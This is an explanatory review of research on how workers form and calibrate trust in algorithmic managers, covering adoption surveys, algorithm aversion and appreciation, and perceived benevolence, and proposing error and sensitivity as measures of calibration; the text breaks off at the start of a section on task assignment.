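# How Workers Calibrate Trust in AI Managers

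## AI managers and what accurate trust in one would be

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do work that human managers used to do, such as assigning tasks, setting shifts, scoring performance, adjusting pay and dismissing people. The software may use machine learning or follow simple rules written by hand. The practice became familiar on digital labour platforms such as Uber, where workers often never speak to a human manager, and ordinary employers now use it too. An AI manager is any system whose outputs direct, evaluate or discipline a worker, even if a human formally approves them.

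People who work under such a system have to decide how far to trust it, usually without seeing how it works. They can trust it too much or too little, or trust it in one respect and distrust it in another. For example, a courier may believe that an app records her deliveries correctly but doubt that it pays her fairly for them.

### Directing, evaluating and disciplining

Kellogg, Valentine and Christin (2020), in *Algorithms at Work*, reviewed research on workplace software and sorted what the software does into three managerial functions. They took these functions from Richard Edwards's 1979 account of how employers get the behaviour they want from workers.

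Directing means specifying what someone should do, in what order, by when and how accurately. Food-delivery platforms direct couriers by using software to show them only some of the open shifts and orders, and couriers choose freely among those.

Evaluating means reviewing work and identifying people who fall short. In one large warehouse, a handheld scanner logged events such as lateness or searching a bin that did not hold the right item. A program turned each worker's log into a score and alerted a manager when the score stayed low.

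Disciplining means punishing and rewarding people to get them to follow directions. For example, ride-hailing platforms deactivate drivers with low passenger ratings and low acceptance rates, which closes their accounts and in effect dismisses them.

A single number can be used to direct, evaluate and discipline a worker. Uber's app offers a driver a trip, records whether she accepts it, and penalises her for refusing, so her acceptance rate serves all three purposes.

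Employers have long done all this with foremen, assembly lines and rulebooks. Kellogg and colleagues argue that software collects more kinds of data than those methods, responds immediately, and is more opaque. Companies keep their data and algorithms secret, most workers lack the training to read them, and even specialists struggle to interpret some machine-learning models.

### How common AI managers are

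Estimates of how common algorithmic management is range from a tenth of employees to nine-tenths of firms, depending on whom surveys cover and what they count. The highest figures come from the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, which summarises a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers that the OECD published in 2025. In the United States, 90% of managers said their firm had adopted at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The average for France, Germany, Italy and Spain was 79%, and Japan's figure was 40%. A firm counted as an adopter if it had any one of fifteen tools, which included electronic recording of working time and did not have to use AI. Tools with more serious consequences for workers were less common. Across all six countries, 23% of managers reported tools that reward good performance and 14% reported tools that sanction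 poor performance.

The Flash Eurobarometer of October 2026, a newer poll for the European Commission, found that 42% of small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies in the European Union use AI or algorithmic management. Press accounts differ on how many use it to monitor staff. EUbusiness, in *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026), reports that 36% of the companies interviewed monitor performance with these tools and 30% use them for logistics, planning and scheduling. The Brussels Times, in *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026), gives the same percentages as shares of the companies that already use the tools. The Brussels Times must be right, because both outlets also give 47% for customer service, which is more than the 42% of companies that use the tools at all. About 15% of all the companies surveyed would then use them to monitor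 performance.

Workers report less exposure than the OECD's figures suggest. In a 2024 survey by Eurofound, the EU agency for working conditions, 19% of employees said a computer program monitors their performance, 18% that one allocates their tasks and 10% that one sets their hours, according to *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026). A firm can own a tool that affects only a few of its staff, and workers may not know that a tool is being used on them. Online platform workers report much more monitoring. WageIndicator's *Algorithmic control shapes platform work* (2026) says that three-quarters of those who answered a survey by Eurofound and the European Labour Authority reported constant time tracking, and half reported surveillance of their screens.

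Software can influence a decision even when a person takes it. A warehouse manager decides what to do about a slow picker, for example, but an alert from the scanner drew his attention to that picker. In the Eurobarometer, about 90% of companies said that people take the decisions, and they described only 2% of decisions as fully automated, but these figures don't measure that influence. In the OECD survey, 27% of managers who use such tools said they had trouble following the logic of the software's decisions or recommendations.

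### Trust, calibration and warrant

The most widely used definition of trust comes from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), who described it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. The person who trusts expects the other party to do something that matters to her, whether or not she can monitor or control that party. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments, lists the three properties that Mayer and colleagues said make someone trustworthy: ability, benevolence and integrity.

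A courier deciding whether to trust the app that calculates her pay can consider its ability, integrity and benevolence. The app has ability if it records her distances and waiting times correctly, and integrity if it applies the rates the company announced, in bad weeks as well as good ones. Benevolence is harder to judge. Philosophers disagree about whether AI systems can be objects of trust at all, partly because trust often involves an expectation of goodwill, while reliance requires only a regular pattern of behaviour. The courier doesn't need to settle that dispute, because the company that set the app's aims can care about her whether or not software can. Her question is whether the company gave her earnings any weight when it chose what the app should maximise.

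Trust in a machine is accurate when it matches what the machine can do. Lee and See call this match calibration in *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review that much later work builds on. Over-trust is trust that exceeds the machine's capabilities. For example, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In under-trust, which Lee and See call distrust, the machine is better than the person believes. They cite paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost some of the benefit.

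Trust can also match trustworthiness by luck. A courier who trusts every app she has ever used, and who works for a company that pays properly, has the right amount of trust for no good reason. Jacovi and colleagues addressed this in 2021 by asking for warranted trust, which Irlenbusch summarizes as trust with a causal connection to how trustworthy the system really is. The courier's trust is unwarranted because nothing in the way she formed it would lead her to lower it if the company quietly changed its pay formula.

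### How a subordinate differs from the user of a tool

Researchers developed much of this vocabulary to describe people who operate a machine or take advice from one. A pilot can switch off the autopilot, and a doctor can ignore a program's suggestion. Their behavior roughly reflects their trust, since they tend to use what they trust and ignore what they don't.

An AI manager's subordinate works under a system her employer chose, and she often cannot refuse its instructions. Kellogg and colleagues describe a feature of Uber and Lyft that assigned drivers their next ride before the current one had ended. Drivers could pause the feature, but it restarted once they logged back in and accepted another ride, and they reported feeling powerless.

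Compliance, or doing what the system says, reveals little about trust. In a telecommunications company that Kellogg and colleagues discuss, a machine-learning system told salespeople which customers to approach. The salespeople worked on commission, could not see the basis for the recommendations, and often disagreed with them. They appeared to follow the system but did not actually do so, and the company eventually fired many of them. A record of how often staff opened the recommendations could still have shown regular use throughout.

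Lee and See distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. In the psychological model they adopt, beliefs feed attitudes, attitudes feed intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. A shortage of time might keep a pilot from acting on an intention, while the risk to her account largely determines whether a driver accepts trips. Irlenbusch likewise warns that nobody can infer calibration from use or acceptance alone, although many of the experiments he reviews have to measure trust by such behaviour. The same caution applies to experiments on algorithm aversion and appreciation, which test whether people prefer a human's judgment or an algorithm's, because a subordinate rarely gets to choose.

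Accurate trust helps even a closely managed worker, because she still makes some decisions herself. A driver decides whether to cross town when the app announces higher fares there, and Kellogg and colleagues cite research in which such surges were often erratic and unreliable. Drivers can waste fuel by trusting the announcements too much or miss real surges by trusting them too little. A warehouse worker decides whether to dispute a score, and any worker can decide whether to keep her own record of hours or look for another job.

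A worker who refuses to cooperate with an AI manager may still have well-calibrated trust in it. Irlenbusch points out that resistance to AI may express a principled concern for dignity or agency. A worker can correctly believe that a camera measures her pace to the second and still object to the camera.

### Reliability and the worker's interests

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help to achieve "an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. Whose goals these are hardly matters with an autopilot, because the pilot, the airline and the manufacturer all want the aircraft to arrive, but it matters a good deal at work. Lee and See also cite two older definitions from Bernard Barber, writing in 1983. The first is an expectation of technically competent performance, and the second is an expectation that some people have a duty to put our interests above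 their own. A worker can reasonably hold the first expectation of an AI manager without the second.

These expectations correspond to two properties of the system. Reliability is how consistently the system does what its operator built it to do. Alignment with worker interests is how far its decisions serve the worker's interests in pay, safety, time, fair treatment and satisfaction. Each can be high or low, which gives four cases. Three of the examples below adapt cases from Kellogg and colleagues, and the rota program is invented.

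| | Serves the worker's interests | Goes against the worker's interests |
|---|---|---|
| **Reliable** | A ride-hailing app detects erratic driving from braking and acceleration data and suggests that the driver rest. | A hospital system restricts when pharmacy assistants can load the storage robots, so that waiting patients get their prescriptions sooner. The assistants' work becomes more intense. |
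| **Unreliable** | A rota program meant to honour the hours staff ask for loses some of their requests. | A platform denies people work over small dips in their ratings, some of which come from customers' mistakes. |

Discussions of trustworthy AI tend to miss the pharmacy assistants' case because an engineer testing the system would have found no faults. It did what the hospital wanted and patients benefited, but the assistants were worse off. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, argue that a system can also comply with European data-protection rules while imposing unreasonable targets, unfair schedules or excessive pressure.

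Evidence that an AI manager is reliable does not show whether it is aligned with workers' interests. If a company shows that its time-tracking software is right in 99 cases out of 100, its staff have good reason to believe their recorded hours, but they have learned nothing about whether the targets attached to those hours are humane. When a system works against a worker, making it more reliable may even leave her worse off, because a less accurate monitor would miss some of her pauses. Conversely, a worker who rightly sees that the software serves the company may wrongly conclude that it also miscounts her hours, and spend her evenings disputing correct records.

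Employers and workers want some of the same things, and a worker's own interests can conflict, so a real system's functions are hard to sort into those that serve the employer and those that serve the worker. Assigning the next ride early, for example, may cut a driver's unpaid waiting but also take away her chance to rest. Lee and See's concept of functional specificity helps describe accurate trust in such a system. It is the degree to which a person's trust attaches to a particular function of a machine instead of the whole. A driver with specific trust might be right to rely on the app's directions and to doubt its fare estimates.

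### Error and sensitivity

Two measures are enough to say how well a worker's trust is calibrated. Error is the value she believes minus the actual value:

error = believed value − actual value

The quantity must be checkable, such as the share of penalties that the company reverses on appeal or the share of shifts on which recorded hours match hours worked. A trust rating of "5 out of 7" has no true value to compare it with. When higher values are better for the worker, positive error means over-trust and negative error means under-trust. The signs reverse for a quantity such as the take rate, the part of the customer's payment that a platform keeps, because a driver who guesses it too low trusts the platform too much.

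Sensitivity is how much trust moves when treatment changes:

sensitivity = change in believed value ÷ change in actual value

A sensitivity of 1 means belief changes as much as treatment does, and 0 means belief does not change. A worker with a sensitivity above 1 overreacts, and one with a sensitivity below 0 trusts the manager more as treatment gets worse. Sensitivity is close to what Lee and See call resolution, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in the machine's capability produces only a small change in trust.

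A worker's estimates can have zero average error and still show no sensitivity. The numbers in the following example are invented. A delivery app promises a bonus on certain orders, and over four months it pays that bonus less and less often. Two couriers, Ana and Ben, each estimate how many of every 100 promised bonuses the app pays.

| Month | Actual | Ana believes | Ana's error | Ben believes | Ben's error |
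|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 70 | −20 | 80 | −10 |
| 2 | 80 | 70 | −10 | 70 | −10 |
| 3 | 60 | 70 | +10 | 50 | −10 |
| 4 | 50 | 70 | +20 | 40 | −10 |
| **Average** | **70** | **70** | **0** | **60** | **−10** |

Ana's average belief is right, but her belief was the same in the fourth month as in the first, while the actual figure fell by 40. Her sensitivity is therefore 0 ÷ −40 = 0. She trusted the app too little when the figure was high and too much when it was low. Ben is too pessimistic every month, but his belief also fell by 40, so his sensitivity is 1.

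Ben's trust is more useful. Suppose the bonus orders are worth taking only if the app pays at least 65 bonuses in every 100. Ana takes them in all four months and loses out in the last two. Ben takes them for two months and then stops. He makes the right choice each month, even though his estimate of the payment rate was never correct. If the threshold were 75, Ben's pessimism would lead him to turn down worthwhile orders in the second month, but Ana would never take a bonus order and would miss two good months.

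Errors can also cancel out across a workforce. If half the staff greatly overrate a system and half greatly underrate it, a survey that reports only the average will make them look well informed. Reporting the average size of individual errors as well, whether they are too high or too low, avoids this problem. On that measure, Ana's errors average 15 points and Ben's average 10.

Sensitivity is harder to study than error because it requires comparing at least two levels of treatment. A researcher can measure error by asking workers once what they believe and comparing their answers with one set of records. To measure sensitivity, she has to follow workers through a change in the system, compare groups that the system treats differently, or vary the treatment herself in an experiment. Ratings of trust on a scale can at least show whether trust moves in the right direction. Measuring either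 error or sensitivity requires a record of what the system did, which the company usually holds.

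## What people expect of an AI boss: competence, fairness and care

Most people form opinions about AI managers before they work under one. New employees start from those opinions when they interpret an odd instruction or an unexplained penalty. Psychologists first studied such opinions about software that makes forecasts and gives advice, and that research started the debate over whether people trust algorithms too little.

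### Aversion and appreciation

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people turn away from a forecasting program after they see it make mistakes, even if it makes smaller mistakes than they do. In the first of five studies, 361 people played the part of a business school admissions officer. They predicted how well real past students had done compared with their classmates, using details such as test scores, essay quality and work experience. A statistical model made predictions from the same details.

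The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw the right answer after each. A second group watched the model make 15 forecasts, a third did both, and a control group skipped this stage. Everyone then forecast results for ten new students after choosing whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's. The bonus was a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

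People who had watched the model were less likely to bet on it. Betting on a human instead cost them money, because human errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in the three studies that used this task. In two other studies, people predicted how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. Human errors were 90–97% larger than the model's, but people who had watched the model were still less likely to choose it. Watching a human make bigger mistakes did not significantly reduce the number who chose the human. In one study the human was a stranger, so people's faith in their own judgment cannot fully explain these results.

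Participants also thought that people are better than a model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. That belief gives them a reason for the double standard, since a person might not repeat an error and a model probably will. Dietvorst and colleagues did not test whether the belief caused the aversion.

Oddly, watching the forecasters made people's beliefs more accurate in the first study. The table gives the share of forecasts that participants thought would fall within five percentiles of the truth. The actual shares are calculated from the bonuses each forecaster would have earned.

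| | The model | The participant |
|---|---|---|
| Believed by people who had seen neither perform | 47% | 37% |
| Believed by people who had seen both perform | 37% | 32% |
| Actual | 18% | 14% |

The control group badly overrated both forecasters. People who had seen both made lower estimates, and they put the model's lead at about 5 percentage points, close to the real lead of 4. Yet across the studies, most people who had watched the model bet on the human, partly because those who were equally confident in both usually chose the human. So people's beliefs about an algorithm can become more accurate while their decisions get worse. But beliefs did not improve in the larger airline study, where people who had seen both forecasters thought the model missed by 6.5 ranks on average. The control group's estimate was 5.1, and the true figure was about 4.4.

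Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite preference among people who had not seen an algorithm fail. They asked 202 people to guess someone's weight from a photograph, gave them an estimate of 163 pounds as advice, and let them revise their guess. Some participants read that the advice was the average guess of people in an earlier experiment, while others read that an algorithm had calculated it from earlier guesses. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm took the average.

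The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

Someone who first guesses 143 pounds and then moves to 153 has gone half the distance to the advice of 163, which is a weight of 50%. Participants gave the advice an average weight of 45% when they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% when they thought it came from people. The person in the photograph weighed 164 pounds, so both groups would have done better to follow the advice more closely, and labeling it as an algorithm's helped because participants then gave it more weight.

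Logg and colleagues found the same preference when people forecast the popularity of songs and the attraction between strangers. The preference was weaker when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. It was also weaker among professionals who forecast regularly, which made them less accurate. Other academics, asked to predict the result of one experiment, expected people to be averse to the algorithm.

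The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that in Dietvorst's control groups, which had not seen the model err, people chose the model more often than the human. People seem to trust an algorithm a good deal until they see it make mistakes, then quickly lose that trust.

### When people prefer AI

Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, pooled 442 results from 163 studies, with 82,078 participants, to find out when people prefer AI and when they prefer humans. They proposed that people prefer AI only when they think that it is more capable than humans at the task and that the task does not need tailoring to the individual. MIT's article about the research, *How we really judge AI* (2025), gives fraud detection as a task that meets both conditions. Job interviews do not meet the second, because applicants want someone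 who can see what is distinctive about them.

Qin and colleagues expressed each preference in standard deviations, which makes results on different scales comparable. When both conditions held, people preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.37). Otherwise, they preferred humans by 0.50 (0.37 to 0.63). Researchers usually call the first effect small and the second medium.

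MIT Sloan explains that coders, rather than the participants in the original studies, rated how capable AI seemed in each context and how much the task called for personalisation. The analysis therefore shows which kinds of task tend to produce aversion, but it gives only indirect evidence of what participants were thinking.

Results also varied widely within each kind of task. For the tasks most favourable to AI, the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* estimates that, with eight outliers removed, 80% of new results would fall between a slight preference for humans (−0.14) and a fairly strong preference for AI (0.67). Individuals also differ. In the tests behind *In Praise of Computation* (2025), people split about equally between a human decision-maker and an algorithm, and a significant number kept their preference after learning more about the algorithm.

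Qin and colleagues pooled only articles published in 2022 or earlier, so the data reflect opinions of much weaker AI. People may now think AI is more capable at many of the same tasks. According to the researchers, that should reduce aversion to AI only where people are content with impersonal treatment. When coders rated AI as more capable but the task as personal, participants still preferred humans by 0.43 standard deviations.

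Some management work, such as planning delivery routes, resembles the tasks on which people prefer AI. But deciding whether a courier had a good reason to be late requires looking at her circumstances that day, and she may want a human to do that no matter how capable the software is.

### Taking advice and taking orders

Many of the pooled studies concern software that advises people, and their findings may not apply to software that manages them. Advice about a stranger's weight, for example, can fail only by being inaccurate. Studies of advice therefore measure trust in an algorithm's ability and provide little evidence about whether people expect the algorithm to serve their interests.

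Getting advice from an algorithm also differs from being managed by one, because a managed worker is the person being judged. Logg and colleagues asked participants to estimate the weight of the person in the photograph, but didn't ask that person how he felt about an algorithm estimating it. An AI manager estimates the worker's own performance, and the estimate can affect her pay.

Some aversion to algorithmic advice may come from people's confidence in their own judgment. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were more willing to bet on a model when the alternative was a stranger's forecast than when it was their own, although the researchers caution against comparing separate studies. A subordinate usually has to compare an AI manager with a human manager rather than with her own judgment, and she may not have much confidence in either manager.

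Even the central finding about errors may not carry over. Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, studied reactions to human and automated decision-makers in personnel selection. Participants initially trusted the automated system less. A breach of trust and an attempt to repair it then both affected trust in the automated system less than trust in the human. This is nearly the reverse of what happened with the forecasting model. People began with more confidence in that model than in the human, and lost more of it. People who expect little of a hiring program may have less trust to lose when it disappoints them.

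*From Tools to Agents*, by Li, Lai and Wang, is a meta-analysis of why people accept AI, covering more than 119,000 people. It makes a related distinction between perspectives that treat AI as a tool and those that treat it as an agent that makes decisions, as an AI manager does.

### Four managerial decisions

Min Kyung Lee tested reactions to management decisions in *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions* (2018). In September 2016, she gave 228 people in the United States one of four short workplace stories. Each story had two versions, which differed only in whether a manager or an algorithm made the decision.

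Two of the stories involved what Lee called mechanical skills. In one, a factory worker receives a maintenance task based on records of which parts wear out. In the other, a café calls a barista in at a few hours' notice because it expects more customers. The other two stories involved human skills: choosing job applicants from their CVs and personal statements, and evaluating a call-centre worker from the content and tone of his calls. A pilot survey of 21 people confirmed that they thought algorithms would be slightly better at the mechanical tasks and humans at the other two.

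Participants rated how fair the decision was and how far they trusted the decision-maker to decide well, both on scales from 1 to 7.

| Decision | Fairness: manager | Fairness: algorithm | Trust: manager | Trust: algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning maintenance work | 6.21 | 5.90 | 5.33 | 5.52 |
| Scheduling a shift | 3.96 | 3.61 | 3.66 | 3.29 |
| Selecting job applicants | 5.78 | 4.20 | 5.37 | 3.55 |
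| Evaluating calls | 6.11 | 3.39 | 5.00 | 2.48 |

Participants rated the algorithm about as highly as the manager on the mechanical tasks and much lower on the human tasks, hiring and evaluation. They found algorithms less fair at these. Lee had expected the opposite, because hiring and evaluation give a manager more room for bias.

Their written answers help explain it. Most thought a program would pick out keywords in a CV and miss qualities that are hard to measure, or would fail to understand tone of voice. Several found it demeaning for a machine to judge a person. A few said that an algorithm could remove favouritism or prejudice from hiring. Lee had expected this argument, but too few people made it to change the averages.

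Participants also held the two decision-makers to different standards. They tended to justify a manager's decision by his position, assuming that he must know how to do the job because he had it, and an algorithm's decision by its efficiency and lack of bias. In the factory story, some people did not fully trust the algorithm because it might have glitches or biased programming, but nobody mentioned that a manager might make a mistake. A worker who reasons this way will overrate a bad manager with an impressive title.

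Some participants said a factory worker might take pride in being picked by his manager for an important task, because it would show the manager's faith in him. When an algorithm made the choice, participants more often mentioned feeling watched or, on the positive side, having a useful tool.

In the scheduling story, people gave low ratings to both the manager and the algorithm, mainly because they thought the short notice was unfair. The manager's trust rating was 1.67 points lower than in the factory story, almost as large a difference as the 1.82 points between manager and algorithm in the hiring story. The stories differ in many ways, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that bad treatment can outweigh any preference about who delivers it.

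Lee's finding of equal trust on mechanical tasks is less certain than the trust gaps on human tasks. Only about 30 people read each combination of story and decision-maker. In the scheduling story, the margin of error allows for a trust gap of about one point in the human manager's favour. The trust question also covered only the quality of decisions, so it measured trust in the decision-maker's competence but not trust that it would look after the worker.

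Lee expected the line between mechanical and human tasks to move as software improved, noting that speech recognition had once required a person. Evaluating the tone of a phone call may also have become a mechanical task since 2016, though participants who called machine evaluation disrespectful were not complaining about its accuracy.

### Care

People may trust a manager for their ability, integrity or benevolence, and they rate AI differently on each. Lee's participants expected algorithms to be efficient and unbiased. In *Toward human-centered AI management*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024) note from their review that people expect more consistency from AI than from human decision-makers, whether they are imagining AI at work or have experienced it. An AI manager can therefore start with an advantage on integrity, in the sense of applying the same rules to everyone.

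People expect less of an AI manager when the job requires understanding feelings. In *The automation of leadership functions* (2021), Höddinghaus, Sondern and Hertel gave 333 workers imaginary work situations led by either a human or a computer. Dong and colleagues cite it as one of several studies in which people doubted that AI could respond to emotions and were reluctant to share personal feelings with an AI manager.

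Li and Bitterly (2024) have studied benevolence most closely, in *How Perceived Lack of Benevolence Harms Trust of Artificial Intelligence Management*. They surveyed working delivery riders and ran three experiments, with 2,350 participants across the four studies. They preregistered all four, recording their plans before collecting the data.

Li and Bitterly say they first interviewed 20 food-delivery riders in Shenzhen about being managed by AI. They then surveyed 400 other riders in Shenzhen and in Linyi, a city in Shandong province. For half of these riders, an algorithm assigned orders, punished lateness with fines or account suspensions, and decided on dismissals with no human involved. The other half used the same app but also had human managers, who held daily check-ins, changed unfair assignments and helped riders challenge automatic penalties.

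Riders who worked under AI alone saw their management as less kind, warm and caring than the other riders did, and they trusted it less. They also rated it as less capable, according to a summary by HKUST, the researchers' university in Hong Kong. That rating seems to conflict with Li and Bitterly's remark that AI has an undeniable advantage in ability and integrity. Software may well match orders to riders faster than a dispatcher can, but a rider who keeps receiving impossible delivery times can reasonably call it less capable than a system in which someone corrects those times.

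In their next study, Li and Bitterly removed the difference in what managers did by keeping pay and performance monitoring the same for everyone. They asked 400 employees in the United States to imagine delivering food for a platform. Half read that their manager was an AI system and half that it was a human regional manager. The AI again scored lower on benevolence and trust. Across the research, lower perceived benevolence went with lower trust, even after Li and Bitterly controlled for how able and honest people thought the manager was.

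Further studies with more than 1,500 US employees tested when this matters most. In one, imagining a traffic accident on the job increased participants' wish to switch away from AI management. In another, participants imagined asking for leave, and an AI manager seemed a bigger problem when the reason was a death in the family than when it was a holiday. Li and Bitterly conclude that people want a manager who can share their emotions in a crisis, but that for routine orders and ordinary time-off requests, an AI can earn comparable trust by being competent.

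The pooled evidence on emotion is less clear. Qin and colleagues replaced their measure of personalisation with a rating of how far each context involved emotions. Where coders thought AI was more capable than humans, people showed no clear preference between the two, whether or not the context was emotional. But an emotional task such as recommending a sad film differs from responding to an employee's bereavement as their manager. Li and Bitterly's result probably depends on the employee needing something from the person in charge.

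### Supportive and abusive bosses

If people distrust AI managers because they doubt that software can care, good treatment might do less to win them over. *How Perceived Lack of Benevolence Harms Trust of Algorithmic Management*, a conference poster by Li and Bitterly, reports an experiment in which the manager was either a human or an AI and the workplace was either supportive or abusive. Participants rated trust from 1 to 7.

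| | Supportive workplace | Abusive workplace | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the human manager | 4.50 | 1.85 | 2.65 |
| Trust in the AI manager | 3.34 | 1.89 | 1.45 |

Trust in the AI varied with treatment about 55% as much as trust in the human did. Similarly, the human's benevolence rating was 3.49 points higher in the supportive workplace than in the abusive one, while the AI's was 1.79 points higher.

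People trusted a supportive AI manager less than a supportive human one, but distrusted abusive AI and human managers equally. Even the supportive AI scored below 4, the midpoint of the scale. Abusive managers were rated near 1.9, which left little room to rate the AI lower than the human. This may partly explain why the two abusive managers scored alike, but it cannot explain why the supportive AI scored lower than the supportive human.

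If workers' trust in an AI manager is not sensitive enough to good treatment, a company that improves its system will gain less trust than it has earned. Companies would then have less reason to improve their systems.

Workers might also have a sound reason to trust an AI manager's kindness less than a human's. People who work for a kind manager for a year learn something about her character, which changes slowly. If software grants every reasonable request over the same period, workers learn how the company has configured it, and the company can change that overnight. But a company can also overrule or replace a human manager, so the argument supports some difference in trust without showing how large it should be.

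### Whether the trust gap is an error

In Li and Bitterly's experiments, people trusted an AI less than a human, even though both acted the same way and sometimes used the same words. This seems to be a clear error on the participants' part. Li and Bitterly themselves say that people judge AI to be less benevolent even when it hasn't acted less benevolently.

But trust concerns what a manager will do next, and the stories didn't say. A participant who imagines a traffic accident may suppose that a human manager could cancel the late penalty, call her family or bend a rule, and that software would do only what its designers foresaw. Those expectations could still be right even though the human and AI managers in the stories had behaved the same way. To show that they are wrong, researchers would have to compare them with how human and AI managers handle accidents at real companies.

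Some of the gap may also reflect a preference. A bereaved employee might want sympathy from someone capable of feeling it, even if she knows that software would grant the same five days' leave. A trust questionnaire cannot easily separate this preference from a prediction that the software would treat her worse.

In the survey of Chinese riders, those under the mixed system may have been right to trust it more. Their human managers corrected unfair assignments and helped contest penalties, so these riders were treated better in at least those respects. Suppose, hypothetically, that the app issues ten unjust fines to each group and the managers get six of their group's fines cancelled. Riders under AI alone would be right to expect ten unjust fines to stand, compared with four for riders with managers. A difference in trust would then mean that both groups had noticed how the system treats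 them.

Li and Bitterly's survey cannot show whether the difference in trust was the right size, which would require a record of how many unfair orders and penalties the managers reversed. The two groups of riders it compared already worked under the different arrangements, and may also have differed in pay, experience or employment terms. Riders trusted the mixed system more when human involvement was highly visible, for example when managers held morning meetings or publicly intervened against a wrong penalty. Visible human review might therefore reduce distrust, but it could also raise trust by more than it improves decisions.

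Studies of this kind treat trust in a human manager as the natural baseline, but the human may be the one workers misjudge. A friendly regional manager might have no power over the pay formula or the dismissal rules. Riders who infer from her warmth that the company will treat them well would then trust the company too much, and riders with no human manager might judge it more accurately. Lee's participants made a similar inference when they took a manager's job title as evidence that he did the job well.

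### Imagining an AI manager and working for one

Most of the evidence comes from vignette studies, in which people react to a described situation. Dong and colleagues suspected that such studies overstate hostility to AI managers. They first surveyed 488 people in the United Kingdom. Of these, 66% disapproved of replacing human managers with AI, about twice the share who disapproved of AI assistants (34.5%) or AI co-workers (29.6%). When the job was to understand personal feelings, 73% were averse to an AI manager.

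Respondents' belief that AI managers would be competent correlated only weakly (0.15) with accepting them. Fears of losing autonomy (−0.46), having no way to appeal (−0.43) and being disrespected (−0.40) correlated negatively with acceptance, and much more strongly. People who reject the idea of an AI boss seem to worry mainly about how it would treat them.

Dong and colleagues then hired 504 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to complete a 100-item personality test that took about 15 minutes. Workers knew that a $1.30 bonus depended on whether they took the test seriously. The researchers randomly assigned them to be judged on this by either an algorithm in the survey or a researcher on the project, and workers knew which. Both applied identical criteria. The next day, 363 of the workers returned for a verdict, which the researchers had deliberately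 made wrong for half of them.

The type of manager made no significant difference to anything the experiment measured. The share of workers who took the test seriously was 63.9% under the algorithm and 64.3% under the researcher. Motivation, sense of autonomy, perceived fairness and willingness to do a similar task again were also much the same. Many results of this kind only show that a study was too small to detect a difference, so it matters that the researchers also tested how strongly the data supported there being no difference. For the share of workers who took the test seriously, the data fitted no difference about 26 times better than a difference.

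Serious workers who were refused the bonus did find the process less fair, and they reacted about as strongly when the algorithm wrongly refused them as when the researcher did. In Li and Bitterly's imagined workplaces, by contrast, treatment affected ratings of the AI about half as much as ratings of the human. The two experiments measured different attitudes, but their differing results are a reason not to assume that workers with a real AI manager will react less to its behavior than to a human manager's.

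Workers who had not taken the test seriously also rated the process as fairer when the verdict favoured them, even though a favourable verdict was wrong in their case. People seem to have judged the process partly by whether it paid them. A worker who does that can come to trust a generous system that makes errors and distrust an accurate one that turns her down.

Dong and colleagues offer three reasons why people might predict their own reactions badly. People generally underestimate how well they will adapt to change. Those who have never had an AI manager have to rely on news coverage, much of it about harsh conditions in Amazon warehouses. And people who can't tell how they would feel after a year under an AI manager may answer an easier question instead, such as how they feel today about giving up their human boss.

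Studies of people who already have AI managers tend to find more positive attitudes, but these workers have chosen to take or keep their jobs, and those who fear losing them may praise the system in case their employer sees their answers. Dong and colleagues therefore favour experiments like theirs, which randomly assign people to do a real task under a human or an AI.

Their experiment is a limited test of employment. It lasted two days and put $1.30 at stake, and workers on Mechanical Turk are used to a platform with little personal contact. The survey respondents and the online workers were different people from different countries, so the results don't show that anyone's opinion changed. The researchers also didn't report a measure of trust, so workers may have distrusted the algorithm and behaved the same anyway.

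Moreover, the human manager did almost nothing that software can't do. The manager was an unseen researcher who applied fixed criteria and had no chance to listen to an excuse or make an exception. Li and Bitterly's theory predicts little difference between human and AI managers in such a case, because filling in a personality test calls for hardly any empathy. The riders in their study, who also had real experience of AI management, did report a difference, and their human managers had intervened on their behalf. Together, the two studies suggest that experienced workers respond more to what a human manager does for them than to whether the manager is human.

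Experience with real tasks does not reliably remove people's preference for human decisions. In a laboratory study that Lee published with Su Baykal in 2017, participants divided an actual task among themselves or had an algorithm divide it, and they judged the algorithm's decisions less fair. Researchers have not yet established how much time in a job or contact with an AI manager it would take to remove that preference.

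Vignettes remain good evidence of what people expect, and those expectations can influence who applies for a job, who objects when an employer announces a new system and who appeals its first bad decision. Vignettes are much weaker evidence of how far the same people will trust the system after six months of its schedules, scores and payslips.

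## Trust when AI assigns tasks, rates work and sets pay

Researchers have also studied people doing real tasks under an AI manager, in settings including a warehouse, a call centre and a video game. Most of these experiments vary one managerial function at a time, and workers react differently to different functions. Several measure how fair workers think the manager is, rather than how much they trust it. Fairness overlaps with integrity, but a worker can think a manager is fair and still doubt its competence.

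### Assigning tasks

Warehouse pickers collect customers' orders using "pick lists" of about 20 items each. Some lists are worse than others because they include heavier items or require more walking. According to Delve's *The trust-building power of task-assignment algorithms*, an article from McGill University, pickers worry about unfairness when a manager hands out the lists.

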